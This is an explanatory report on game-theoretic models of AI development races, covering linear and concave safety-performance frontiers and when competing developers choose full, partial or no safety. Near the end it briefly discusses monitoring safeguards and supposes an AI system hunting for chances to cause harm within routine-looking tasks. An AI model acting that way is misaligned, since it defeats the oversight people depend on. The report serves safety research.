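# Linear and concave safety–performance tradeoffs in AI race models: when developers choose full safety, partial safety or none

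## Safety, performance and winning: the parts of a race model

AI race models are mathematical models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence, whether companies or states. Many build on older economic models of patent races, in which firms spend money to reach an invention first. The AI versions add the risk that the winner's system will cause a disaster. Precautions reduce this risk, but they also make a developer's system less capable or slow its development. Researchers use the models to work out how much safety competing developers will choose.

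In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one obstacle to such a slowdown, which is that each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it holds back. This explains why competition puts pressure on safety, but not whether a small increase in competition would lead a developer to trim its precautions or drop them all.

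A race model needs three parts. A frontier sets how much performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A contest success function turns the developers' performances into chances of winning. A payoff is the number each developer tries to maximize.

### The safety–performance frontier

The safety level, s, measures how much precaution a developer takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Performance, p, is whatever helps a developer win the race, such as capability or speed. The safety–performance frontier, p = f(s), is the highest performance a developer can reach at each safety level. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of one race model, uses the same definition.

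The invented numbers below show three shapes a frontier can take. In every row, performance is 100 with no precautions and 20 with full precautions, and only the values in between differ.

| Frontier | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, p = 100 − 80s | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Concave, p = 100 − 80s² | 100 | 95 | 80 | 55 | 20 |
| Convex, p = 20 + 80(1 − s)² | 100 | 65 | 40 | 25 | 20 |

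On the linear frontier, each additional quarter of safety lowers performance by 20 points. On the concave frontier, successive quarters lower it by 5, 15, 25 and 35 points, so early precautions reduce performance much less than the last ones. On the convex frontier the order is reversed, with drops of 35, 25, 15 and 5 points, as might happen if a developer had to slow down a great deal before any safety work became effective.

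Whether a tradeoff is linear or concave depends on how safety, s, is measured. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let s be the probability that the winner's technology works without a disaster, and assume that safety lowers performance "in a linear fashion". Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, measure safety in odds instead. Odds of 1 mean that a developer avoids disaster half the time, odds of 3 three quarters of the time, and odds of 9 nine times in ten. If each unit of odds lowers performance by one unit, then raising the probability of safety from 0 to 0.5 lowers performance by one unit, raising it to 0.75 lowers performance by two more, and raising it to 0.9 by another six, so a tradeoff that is linear in odds is sharply concave in probability.

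Jensen and colleagues also show how a frontier can arise. Each developer in their model buys computing power and uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety. Performance is p = B·X_p^β and safety is A·X_s^α·p^(−θ). The exponents α and β set how fast safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power used for them, and θ sets how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the researchers' term for the performance a developer gives up to have a safe system.

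Models usually assume that the developer operates on its frontier. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* finds this assumption reasonable when a developer picks precautions by how much safety each one adds relative to the performance it gives up. A company that adopts precautions to satisfy regulators, staff or the public may instead pick whatever those groups find convincing, and get less safety than it could have for the same loss of performance.

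### The contest success function

Performance helps a developer only through its effect on who wins. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* gives the general form: developer i wins with probability

q_i = g_i(p_i) / Σ_j g_j(p_j),

where g_i is a score that rises with performance. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) derives this form from two conditions. More performance must always raise a developer's chance, unless that developer is already certain to win. And splitting the chances first among groups of contestants, then within each group, must give the same result as splitting them all at once.

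Jensen and colleagues use performance itself as the score, so a developer with 60 points against a rival's 40 wins 60 percent of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logistic form, in which the score is e raised to the power mp, where p is performance and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In this form, only the performance gap between rivals affects their chances. With two developers and a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50. When m is 0, all developers have the same chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed in an early race model, *Racing to the Precipice*.

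Nobody has measured decisiveness directly for the AI industry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, chose a value for it that makes three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, the share assumed for a full-speed race. With that value, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the commercial prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

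### The payoff

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity: how bad that outcome is for the developer, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster). With two developers, i and j, the expected payoff of developer i is

U_i = s_i q_i + (1 − e) s_j q_j.

Suppose a developer has a 0.6 chance of winning and a safety level of 0.8, its rival has a safety level of 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The developer's payoff is 0.8 × 0.6 from its own victories plus 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 from the rival's, or 0.58.

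This is a multiplicative payoff, because it multiplies the chance of winning by the chance that the winner's AI is safe. An additive payoff sums separate terms for performance and safety, for example U = p + v(s), where v(s) is the value of safety in points of performance. Under the multiplicative form, a developer that will probably win has more to gain from its own safety than one that will probably lose, whereas under the additive form safety is worth the same to both.

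### Best choices and curvature

A developer's best choice is the safety level that gives it the highest payoff, given its rivals' choices. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. A best choice is called a corner solution if it lies at an end of the range, s = 0 or s = 1, and an interior solution, which here means partial safety, if it lies between the ends.

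The best choice depends on how the frontier curves relative to the payoff. This is easiest to see with the additive payoff, where a developer gains from adding another quarter of safety if that quarter is worth more than the performance given up for it. The table compares the performance given up on each of the frontiers above with three invented patterns for the value of each quarter.

| Frontier | Cost of each quarter | Worth of each quarter | Best choice |
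|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | s = 0.5 |
| Linear | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 35, 25, 15, 5 | s = 0.5 |
| Concave | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | s = 1 |

If each added quarter of safety is worth a constant 20 to the developer, then on the concave frontier the developer stops at half safety, where the rising performance loss per quarter matches that worth. On the linear frontier the loss per quarter is constant, but the developer also stops at half safety if the worth of each quarter falls from 35 to 5. A linear frontier can therefore lead to partial safety. If the worth instead rises from 6 to 42, it exceeds the performance loss at every step on the concave frontier, and the developer chooses full safety.

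The curvature of U(s) = f(s) + v(s) is f″(s) + v″(s). A smooth payoff has an interior best choice only where its slope is zero and it curves downward. In a race, the payoff's curvature also depends on the contest success function, which converts performance into a chance of winning. The logistic form curves upward while a developer trails, so its chance of winning rises faster as it catches up, and curves downward once it leads.

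### Corners and jumps

Corners and jumps are easy to confuse. A corner is a choice of either full safety or none, while a jump is a finite change in chosen safety caused by an arbitrarily small change in conditions.

A developer's safety level can fall to zero gradually, without any jump. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the better performer always wins and each side knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives 0.1, and no lead gives 0.

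The convex frontier above produces a real jump. Suppose safety is worth w points in total, spread evenly over the range from none to full. Full safety then yields 20 + w, no safety yields 100, and every level between yields less than the better of the two, so the developer takes full precautions at w = 81 and none at w = 79. A jump can also run from one partial level to another, if the payoff has two peaks and the lower one rises above the other. Tipping is a shift of the developers as a group from one equilibrium to another, either because several equilibria exist or because the one they were in has disappeared.

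A large response can also be continuous. Labs in Gan's model keep 5 percent of their computing power for safety and choose how much of the rest to put into capability research, so they show caution by slowing their research. Halving the decisiveness of the contest lowers the research share from 50 percent to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 95 percent, the highest the model allows. That maximum is a corner solution, but in the baseline the share rises to it steeply and continuously as decisiveness increases.

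### What tighter competition can mean

Researchers use "more competition" for at least five changes to a model.

- A larger prize. Gan measures it as the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner of the contest. Only the product of this share and decisiveness enters the condition for a racing equilibrium, so halving either one slows the labs by the same amount. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the value of winning at 1, which leaves enmity to carry any change in what a developer stands to lose.
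- More rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In Gan's baseline the research share is 11 percent with two labs, 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four. That baseline holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any common pace. If each added lab instead brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs enter, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.
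- A more decisive contest. When developers do not know their rivals' capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that disaster risk rises with decisiveness wherever there is any risk. When capabilities are public their result is weaker: risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in a lottery, and they do not prove that it rises at every point between.
- A smaller lead. This works through what developers know. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while a leader that knows only its own capability cannot respond to a gap it does not see.
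- Greater enmity. By the same lead-over-enmity rule, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses full safety at an enmity of 0.3, a level of 0.5 at an enmity of 0.6, and 0.3 at full enmity.

A model's results may change smoothly with one of these and abruptly with another. The number of rivals can only change by whole firms, so even a large response to one more entrant is not a jump in the sense above.

This report tests the claim that competition pushes a developer to full safety or none when its safety–performance frontier is linear, and leaves it at partial safety when the frontier is concave. The claim also needs the unstated premise that the payoff, which includes the contest success function, is not curved enough to override the effect of the frontier's shape.

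## Why a straight-line tradeoff can lead to full safety or none

For a single developer with no rival, the argument takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the payoff is additive, U = a·p + b·s, where a is the value of a unit of performance and b is the value of going from no safety to full safety. Suppose also that the frontier is the straight line p = 1 − k·s, so that full safety lowers performance by k. Substituting the frontier into the payoff gives

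U = a(1 − k·s) + b·s = a + (b − a·k)s.

The slope, b − a·k, does not depend on s, so each additional bit of safety changes the payoff by the same amount, however much safety the developer already has. If b is larger than a·k, every precaution is worth taking and the developer chooses s = 1. If b is smaller, no precaution is worth taking and the developer chooses s = 0. If the two are equal, every safety level yields the same payoff. The developer might then choose partial safety, but the slightest change in a, b or k would move it to full safety or none.

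For example, with a = 100 and k = 0.8, full safety subtracts 80 from the developer's payoff. If the benefit of full safety adds back 81, the payoff is 100 with no precautions, 100.5 at half safety and 101 at full safety. If the benefit adds back only 79, the payoff falls from 100 with no precautions to 99.5 at half safety and 99 at full safety.

Trade economists call the same result complete specialisation. An online economics textbook from Macmillan describes a country with 25 workers, each of whom can produce either 4 bushels of wheat or 2 yards of cloth, however many others do the same work. The country can make 100 bushels, 50 yards, or any mix on the straight line between them, giving up 2 bushels for each yard. Suppose a yard sells abroad for 2.1 bushels. A worker who moves from wheat to cloth then earns the country 4.2 bushels instead of 4. This is true of every worker, so all 25 should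 move. If the price were 1.9 bushels, a worker making cloth would earn only 3.8, so all 25 should stay in wheat. eCampusOntario's *Comparative Advantage and the Standard Trade Model* concludes more generally that with a straight-line frontier, each country produces only the good in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning the one for which it gives up less of the other good than its trading partner does.

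*Technology and International Income Distribution*, a textbook chapter on trade, attributes this outcome to constant opportunity costs, which it contrasts with the rising costs along a bowed-out (concave) frontier. It also describes two cases in which a country with a straight frontier still makes both goods. The first is a country that does not trade, which has to produce both because its residents want some of each. The second is a country so large that it can affect the world price. For example, Mexico could not supply the whole American market for tomatoes, so the price would settle at American costs and American farmers would keep growing some.

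Both exceptions have counterparts in a race. A payoff that rewards safety and performance in combination has the same effect as the residents' taste for both goods, and a developer whose performance changes the value of further performance is like the large country. The analogy is imperfect because a country that makes only cloth can still buy wheat, but a developer that puts everything into performance cannot exchange some of it for safety.

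### A race between two developers

The following race is a worked example with invented numbers. Developer i wins with probability

q_i = 1/2 + (p_i − p_j)/(2M),

where M is the lead that makes victory certain, so a small M means a decisive contest. The winner receives a prize V. Developer i's unsafe work adds h(1 − s_i) to the probability of a disaster, and a disaster costs each developer D. The payoff is

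U_i = V·q_i − D·h(1 − s_i) − D·h(1 − s_j).

Both developers are on the frontier p = 1 − k·s, with k no larger than M. The slope of U_i in the developer's own safety level is then

hD − Vk/(2M).

Here hD is the expected harm to itself that a developer avoids by going from no safety to full safety, and Vk/(2M) is the share of the prize it gives up, on average, by doing so. Neither depends on s_i or s_j, so the developer goes to one end of the range whatever its rival does. The switch from full safety to none comes where the two are equal, at

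V* = 2MhD/k.

With M = k = 1, h = 0.1 and D = 100, V* is 20. The table gives a developer's payoff on either side of that value.

| Prize | Own safety | Rival at full safety | Rival at no safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 19 | Full | 9.5 | −10 |
| V = 19 | None | 9 | −10.5 |
| V = 21 | Full | 10.5 | −10 |
| V = 21 | None | 11 | −9.5 |

Full safety is better in both columns at V = 19, and no safety is better in both at V = 21. Raising the prize by about a tenth therefore makes both developers go straight from full safety to none. But a developer gains only 0.5 by switching. When V is close to V*, its payoff barely changes with its level of safety, so a small factor outside the model, such as a modest fine or objections from staff, could keep it at full safety or lead it to choose partial safety.

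In the formula, V* rises when the contest is less decisive, when a disaster is more likely or more damaging, or when safety reduces performance less. If full safety lowers one developer's performance by only 0.5, that developer switches at a prize of 40 instead of 20. At prizes between 20 and 40, it keeps all of its precautions while a rival with k = 1 drops all of its own. Average safety across the two is then one half, although neither has chosen partial safety, so we can't tell from an industry average whether individual developers have chosen full safety, partial safety or none.

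Together, the developers would do better with full safety at every prize. The sum of their payoffs is

V − 2hD[(1 − s_1) + (1 − s_2)],

which rises with both safety levels however large V is. One of them always receives the prize, so whatever one developer adds to its chance of winning, the other loses. At V = 21 each gets 10.5 if both are fully safe and −9.5 if neither is, but a developer with a safe rival can raise its own payoff from 10.5 to 11 by dropping its precautions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The temptation grows with the prize. At V = 100, a developer would gain 40 by breaking an agreement on full safety.

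Developers acting separately choose differently than they would jointly because each ignores the harm it does to its rival and each tries to take the prize from the other. If each developer counted the harm to both, V* would rise to 40, but they would still switch from full safety to none at that value. If they split the prize evenly whoever came first, they would choose full safety at any V. Gan separates these two causes in a model of three labs. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when the labs race, and it comes to about 4 percent under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of that gap, but the share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent. If the assumed probability when the labs race is 25 percent instead, the average falls to 44 percent.

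### What the argument needs

A payoff that is straight or curves upward in a developer's own safety level is always highest at an end of the range. The same rule applies to other choices. In one proof, Fudenberg and Koh use a payoff's linearity in speed to show that full speed is best while a firm's capability is below the safety threshold. Five premises make the payoff in the worked example straight, and the conclusion depends much more on some of them than on others.

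One assumption behind the all-or-nothing result is that equal increases in safety reduce performance by equal amounts. A convex frontier leaves the results of full safety and no safety unchanged but makes partial safety worse. If the frontier in the example were p = (1 − s)², a developer facing a fully safe rival at V = 20 would get 10 with either full safety or none, but only 7.5 with half safety. A concave frontier can lead developers to choose partial safety. Gan's labs show how the performance lost can vary. Cutting the share of computing power used for research from 50 to 25 percent delays their most advanced system by about 4 months. By Gan's formula, a further cut to 12.5 percent would add another 4.5 months, even though it is half as large in percentage points.

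The argument also depends on each unit of performance adding the same amount to the chance of winning. In the logistic contest, this is only approximately true, and only while the developers are nearly level. Because of the logistic function's curvature, a developer that would trail at any safety level it could choose still chooses either full safety or none, while a leader may choose partial safety.

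Expected harm also has to fall by the same amount with each unit of safety. If the last precautions remove more harm than the first, as with a security system that is of little use while any gap remains, the payoff curves upward and the best choice is still full safety or none. If the first precautions remove most of the harm, a developer may stop partway even with a straight-line tradeoff.

The premises about how performance and harm vary with s matter only in combination, because the scale for s is partly a matter of convention. Suppose performance and expected harm both fall in proportion to s². The frontier is concave when plotted against s, but each point of performance given up still removes the same amount of harm, so the developer still chooses full safety or none. The argument requires a straight line between performance and expected harm, so a straight line on a chart of performance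 against some safety score is weak evidence for it.

The additive payoff is the most fragile assumption. In the example, a disaster subtracts D from the payoff but leaves the prize intact, so the value of winning does not depend on safety. In a multiplicative payoff it does, and the payoff can curve downward even when the tradeoff is a straight line. The example also simplifies by adding the two developers' disaster risks, although two independent risks of 10 percent combine to 19 percent, not 20. Correcting this leaves the payoff straight in a developer's own safety level, so the developer still chooses full safety or none. However, its best choice now depends on its rival's, which can create two equilibria at the same prize.

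Finally, the developer must be free to choose any level of safety between none and full. A developer that prefers full safety or none would make the same choice without the intermediate levels, but a model that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" cannot provide evidence that developers avoid partial safety.

### Corner solutions in contest theory

Economists have studied almost the same problem, in which two contestants each choose how much effort to make. Each unit of effort lowers a contestant's payoff by the same amount, and the probability of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts. In the worked example, a developer's effort is the performance it gains by giving up safety, so zero effort means full safety. The loss in payoff is the extra expected harm.

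*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that, in the logistic version, two contestants who value the prize differently cannot both settle on a positive effort. At any pair of efforts, one more unit raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount. Because they value the prize differently, that increase cannot be worth exactly one unit of effort to both. With a decisiveness of 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to both sides, neither gains from making any effort, and each wins half the time. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more makes an effort of 65.8 and wins 93 percent of the time, while the other makes no effort. The result depends on every unit of effort reducing a contestant's payoff equally. If each further unit reduces it by more than the last, both sides can be active.

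Ewerhart (2021) restates this result in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, along with a version by Baik (1998) that allows other bell-shaped distributions of luck. Below a threshold value of the prize, both contestants put in no effort. Above it, any equilibrium in which nobody randomises has exactly one active contestant, though such an equilibrium does not always exist. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* reports the same pattern for more than two contestants, with at most one active as long as luck plays a large or moderate part in the outcome.

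In these results, only the inactive contestants are at a corner, spending nothing. The active side in Hirshleifer's example could spend far more than 65.8 but stops there because the logistic curve flattens as its lead grows. In an equivalent race, the developer that values winning less keeps full safety, while the other gives up some of its safety but possibly not all. A straight-line tradeoff is therefore not enough to push both developers to either full safety or none.

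The straight-line contest in Che and Gale (2000), *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, matches the worked example more closely. Che and Gale used it to cover the whole range between a lottery and an auction in which every bidder pays. In Ewerhart's analysis of that contest, both sides make no effort if neither values the prize above a threshold, which is V* with the costs of the worked example. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, derive a wider family that includes this contest. In this family, the amount a contestant's effort adds to its chance of winning does not depend on the others' efforts, so each contestant has a best choice whatever the others do. The worked example has this property, since the better choice is the same in both columns of the table.

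The property fails once a contestant's chance of winning reaches 0 or 1, because more effort can't raise it above 1 and more restraint can't lower it below 0. Che and Gale's contestants can exert enough effort to reach that point. Ewerhart finds that when both contestants value the prize above the threshold, there is no equilibrium in fixed choices, so they have to randomise. The worked example avoids this only because k is no larger than M, so even when a developer with no precautions faces one with full precautions, its lead is no larger than the lead needed to guarantee victory.

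Halving M to 0.5 shows what happens otherwise. V* falls to 10. Suppose the prize is 12:

- Against a fully safe rival, a developer cuts its safety to 0.5, which already makes it certain to win.
- Against a rival at 0.5, it cuts to 0.
- Against a rival at 0, it returns to full safety, because even dropping every precaution would give it only an even chance.

These replies never settle on fixed choices, but in one equilibrium with randomised choices, each developer picks full safety with probability 1/6 and a safety level of 0.4 with probability 5/6. The frontier is straight, harm is linear in safety and the payoff is additive, yet each developer chooses partial safety most of the time. A straight frontier therefore leads to full safety or none only if the contest is also linear over every lead a developer could gain.

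Diminishing returns to effort can remove the all-or-nothing choice. In *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) study rivals who spend money on evidence to persuade an audience, where each further dollar is less likely than the last to produce something useful. The price of effort is still constant, but both sides can choose an amount between zero and the maximum. They note that the same could in principle happen in the contests of Baik and of Che and Gale if each unit of effort cost more than the last. In one of their examples, spending grows with the square of the prize's value, starting from the smallest prize. A developer in that position would give up a little safety for a small prize and more for a larger one, with no threshold like V* at which its choice would jump.

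## How diminishing returns lead to partial safety

On a straight frontier, a developer with the additive payoff U = a·p + b·s switches from full safety to none at a single value of a/b, the worth of performance relative to safety. On a frontier that bends outward, its safety declines gradually instead. A convenient family of such frontiers is

p^γ + s^γ = 1,

where p and s both run from 0 to 1 and γ sets the curvature. The frontier is a straight line at γ = 1 and a quarter circle at γ = 2.

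At any point on the curve, a small increase in safety lowers performance by (s/p)^(γ−1) per unit. The developer gains b from each unit of safety and loses a·(s/p)^(γ−1) from the lower performance. When γ is above 1, the loss starts at zero and grows without limit as the developer approaches full safety, so it equals the gain at exactly one point:

s/p = (b/a)^(1/(γ−1)).

On the quarter circle, this simplifies to s/p = b/a, or s = b/√(a² + b²). The developer's safety level is 0.89 when a/b is 0.5, 0.71 when it is 1, 0.45 when it is 2 and 0.24 when it is 4. At a/b = 4, performance is already 97 percent of its maximum. Dropping the remaining safety would raise performance by only 3 percentage points, so the developer keeps it.

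The table gives the chosen safety level for four values of γ.

| a/b | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 1 | any level | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Linear and concave frontiers therefore differ by degree. At γ = 1.1 the frontier is concave, yet raising a/b from 1 to 1.25 cuts safety from about 0.53 to 0.10. Safety falls continuously (it is 0.29 at a/b = 1.1), but someone who observed the developer only before and after the change could easily mistake the fall for a jump. A 1 percent rise in a/b lowers the ratio of safety to performance by about 10 percent at γ = 1.1 and by about 1 percent at γ = 2.

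On these curves, the first bit of safety takes almost nothing from performance and the last bit takes an enormous amount, so the developer never chooses full safety or none. On a less extreme concave frontier, such as p = 100 − 40s − 40s², safety lowers performance at a rate of 40 points per unit at the start and 120 at the end. If full safety is worth w points of performance to the developer, and partial safety a proportional share, the developer chooses no safety when w is below 40, full safety when it is above 120, and s = (w − 40)/80 in between. As the frontier straightens towards p = 100 − 80s, the range of w that leads to partial safety narrows until it closes at w = 80. A concave frontier therefore leads to partial safety under a range of conditions, but outside that range the developer may still choose full safety or none.

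### Dividing a fixed budget

The simplest source of a concave frontier is a fixed budget with diminishing returns. Suppose a developer uses a share x of its budget for performance and the rest for safety, and each activity produces its input raised to the power β:

p = x^β and s = (1 − x)^β.

Raising p and s to the power 1/β and adding them gives p^(1/β) + s^(1/β) = 1, so γ = 1/β. With square-root returns (β = 0.5), the frontier is the quarter circle, and splitting the budget evenly produces 71 percent of the maximum of each. With constant returns (β = 1), the frontier is the straight line, and an even split produces 50 percent of each. With increasing returns, the frontier is convex. At β = 2, an even split produces only 25 percent of each, so a developer that values both equally gets a payoff of 0.5 from splitting its budget and 1 from putting everything into either activity. The formula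 for s/p then gives the worst point on the frontier, and the developer chooses either full safety or none.

The frontier is concave even if only one of the two activities has diminishing returns. For example, if performance grows in proportion to its budget and safety grows with the square root of its budget, the frontier is p = 1 − s².

Diminishing returns also mean that a developer's safety level can be much higher than the share of its budget it uses for safety. On the quarter circle that share is s², or 80, 50, 20 and 6 percent at a/b = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. A developer that uses 6 percent of its budget for safety reaches 24 percent of the maximum safety level. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic figures that put safety at about 6 percent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. We can't turn such a share into a safety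 level without knowing β, because at β = 0.9 the same 6 percent would give only 8 percent of the maximum rather than 24.

Gan's model in that paper has square-root returns to both capability and safety research. A single lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Half of its safety learning, such as what it learns from studying models already in use, doesn't depend on how much computing power goes to safety research. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the lab takes computing power for safety from capability research alone, Gan's formulas give the following tradeoff, with pace measured at a given date and level of capability.

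| Safety share | Research share | Pace of capability research | Rate of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 35% | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 15% | 0.55 | 1.91 |

Going from 5 to 10 percent adds about 4 units of learning for each unit of pace given up, while going from 20 to 40 percent adds about 1.4. Gan assumed these exponents rather than estimating them from data, so the table illustrates how a concave frontier arises but is not evidence that labs face one.

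In this model, each additional unit of safety knowledge also removes less risk than the one before. Each unit multiplies the remaining hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe, by about 0.37, so the first removes 63 percent of the original hazard, the second 23 percent and the third 9 percent. Even if learning grew in proportion to computing power, this would make the tradeoff between performance and expected harm curved, and that is the tradeoff that matters for the corner argument.

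Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, arrives at the same quarter circle from geometry. Young treats safety and capability as two directions in the space of a language model's internal representations, and assumes that training can shift those representations by a distance of at most B. If the two directions are at right angles, the gains in safety and capability satisfy

ΔS² + ΔC² = B².

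The squares of the two gains add up to a fixed total, which is equivalent to splitting a budget with square-root returns. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, a shift towards safety partly reverses capability. By Young's formula, 87 percent of the maximum safety gain is then possible with no loss of capability, and getting the remaining 13 percent lowers capability by half of B. The tradeoff is a straight line only when the directions are exactly opposed.

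The result holds for small changes to a model and for its average behaviour. Safety against deliberate attacks depends on worst-case behaviour, and Young expects it to reduce capability more and to have a more complicated frontier.

Diminishing returns do not always keep a developer from choosing an extreme. Labs in Gan's racing model also have square-root returns to research, yet when four or five labs compete, each raises its research share to the 95 percent limit. Compared with a 50 percent share, this saves only 3.4 months of the 18 needed to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff in this model, and even at 95 percent, the better odds of winning outweigh the hazard that another month of delay would remove.

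### Adopting the cheapest safeguards first

A frontier can also be concave because developers have several safeguards to choose from. Suppose one safeguard adds 30 points of safety and lowers performance by 2, a second adds 40 and lowers it by 8, and a third adds 30 and lowers it by 20. A developer that wants to gain safety while losing as little performance as possible adopts them in that order. Each safeguard then lowers performance more per point of safety than the one before it, which makes the frontier concave even though no single safeguard has diminishing returns.

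As competition raises a/b, the developer drops the safeguards one by one, starting with the expensive one. It keeps that safeguard only while 30b is more than 20a, that is, while a/b is below 1.5. The limit is 5 for the moderate safeguard and 15 for the cheap one.

| a/b | Safeguards kept | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | All three | 100 | 70 |
| 1.5 to 5 | Cheap and moderate | 70 | 90 |
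| 5 to 15 | Cheap only | 30 | 98 |
| Above 15 | None | 0 | 100 |

Safety falls in jumps here, since an arbitrarily small rise in a/b can trigger each drop. Safety would still fall in jumps if the developer could apply a safeguard to only part of its work. The frontier would then consist of three straight segments, each with its own switching point, and the developer would still choose the points where the segments meet. With many small safeguards instead of three large ones, the jumps would be smaller and the decline closer to smooth.

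The example assumes that each safeguard adds the same amount of safety regardless of which others are in place. If two safeguards catch the same failures, the second adds less than it would alone, and the frontier bends more sharply. If one is useless without the other, such as a monitor that flags suspicious actions and a team that reviews the flags, the developer has to adopt or drop them together, which makes the step larger.

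It also assumes that the developer, or whoever influences it, picks safeguards by efficiency. Redwood Research expects this from a developer that takes the risks seriously but is hurrying because of a rival, and where employees can bargain directly, for instance by threatening to quit, since they can choose which concessions to ask for. A legislature, however, has to pick measures in advance, and partly by whether outsiders can verify them. If it required only the safeguard in the example that reduces performance most, the developer would gain 30 points of safety and lose 20 of performance, when the other two would have added 70 and lost 10. Redwood Research thinks cases of outside pressure are plausibly more important. A developer's actual tradeoff may then have no regular shape, because the order in which it adopts safeguards depends on politics.

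Developers can also take resources for safety first from where the loss is smallest. In Gan's single-lab model, the lab can raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking computing power from customers, without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose 22 percent of their computing power but only 11.5 percent of the value of their services, because Gan assumes this value also grows with the square root of computing power. Each further cut hurts customers more, and in Gan's calibration a large enough safety programme should draw on capability research too. If only capability decides who wins, the first part of this frontier is flat. If revenue from customers pays for the next round of computing power, even these early precautions weaken the developer's position in the race.

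### Blending two options

More generally, a frontier can't be convex if the developer can blend its options. Suppose a fast system with no precautions has a performance of 100, and a slow system with full precautions has a performance of 20. A developer that uses each for half of its tasks gets a performance of 60 and, if risk is spread evenly over the tasks, half of the possible safety. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two systems. The frontier is the best the developer can do, so it must lie on or above that line. The same holds for any two options the developer can blend, so the frontier is either straight or concave. A developer that can blend in this way would therefore not face the convex frontier in the first section's table, where performance is 40 at half safety.

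Averaging a single model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from before and after alignment training has a similar effect. In Young's geometry, this gives a straight line inside the curved frontier, so averaging is a workable compromise but not the best one.

The blending argument rules out convex frontiers, but a developer on the straight line still chooses either full safety or none under the additive payoff. To get above the line, the developer has to use the slow system selectively, on the tasks where it prevents the most harm. Suppose 10 percent of tasks carry 80 percent of the expected harm. Taking full precautions on only those tasks gives 80 percent of the possible safety at a performance of 92, while random blending would give the same safety at a performance of 36.

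The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to very expensive safeguards. A safeguard that makes an action 100 times as costly adds only about 10 percent to total costs if the developer uses it for one action in a thousand, but roughly doubles them if the developer uses it for one in a hundred. The essay suggests identifying the most critical tasks, such as developing and deploying frontier models, and arranging work so that the dangerous steps involve only a small amount of computation. Companies similarly give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account. The savings depend on how well a developer can tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones, which is harder if an AI system is looking for an opportunity to do harm in a task that seems routine.

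The blending argument can fail for catastrophic risks, because a single failure may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that using the fast system for every task would cause a disaster with a probability of 99 percent, and that the risks of different tasks are independent. Halving its use raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.01 to the square root of 0.01, or 0.1, whereas simple averaging would predict about 0.5. The developer gives up half of the performance advantage and is still 90 percent likely to cause a disaster. Each further cut in use lowers the risk by more than the one before. This is the convex case, in which a developer with an additive payoff again chooses full safety or none.

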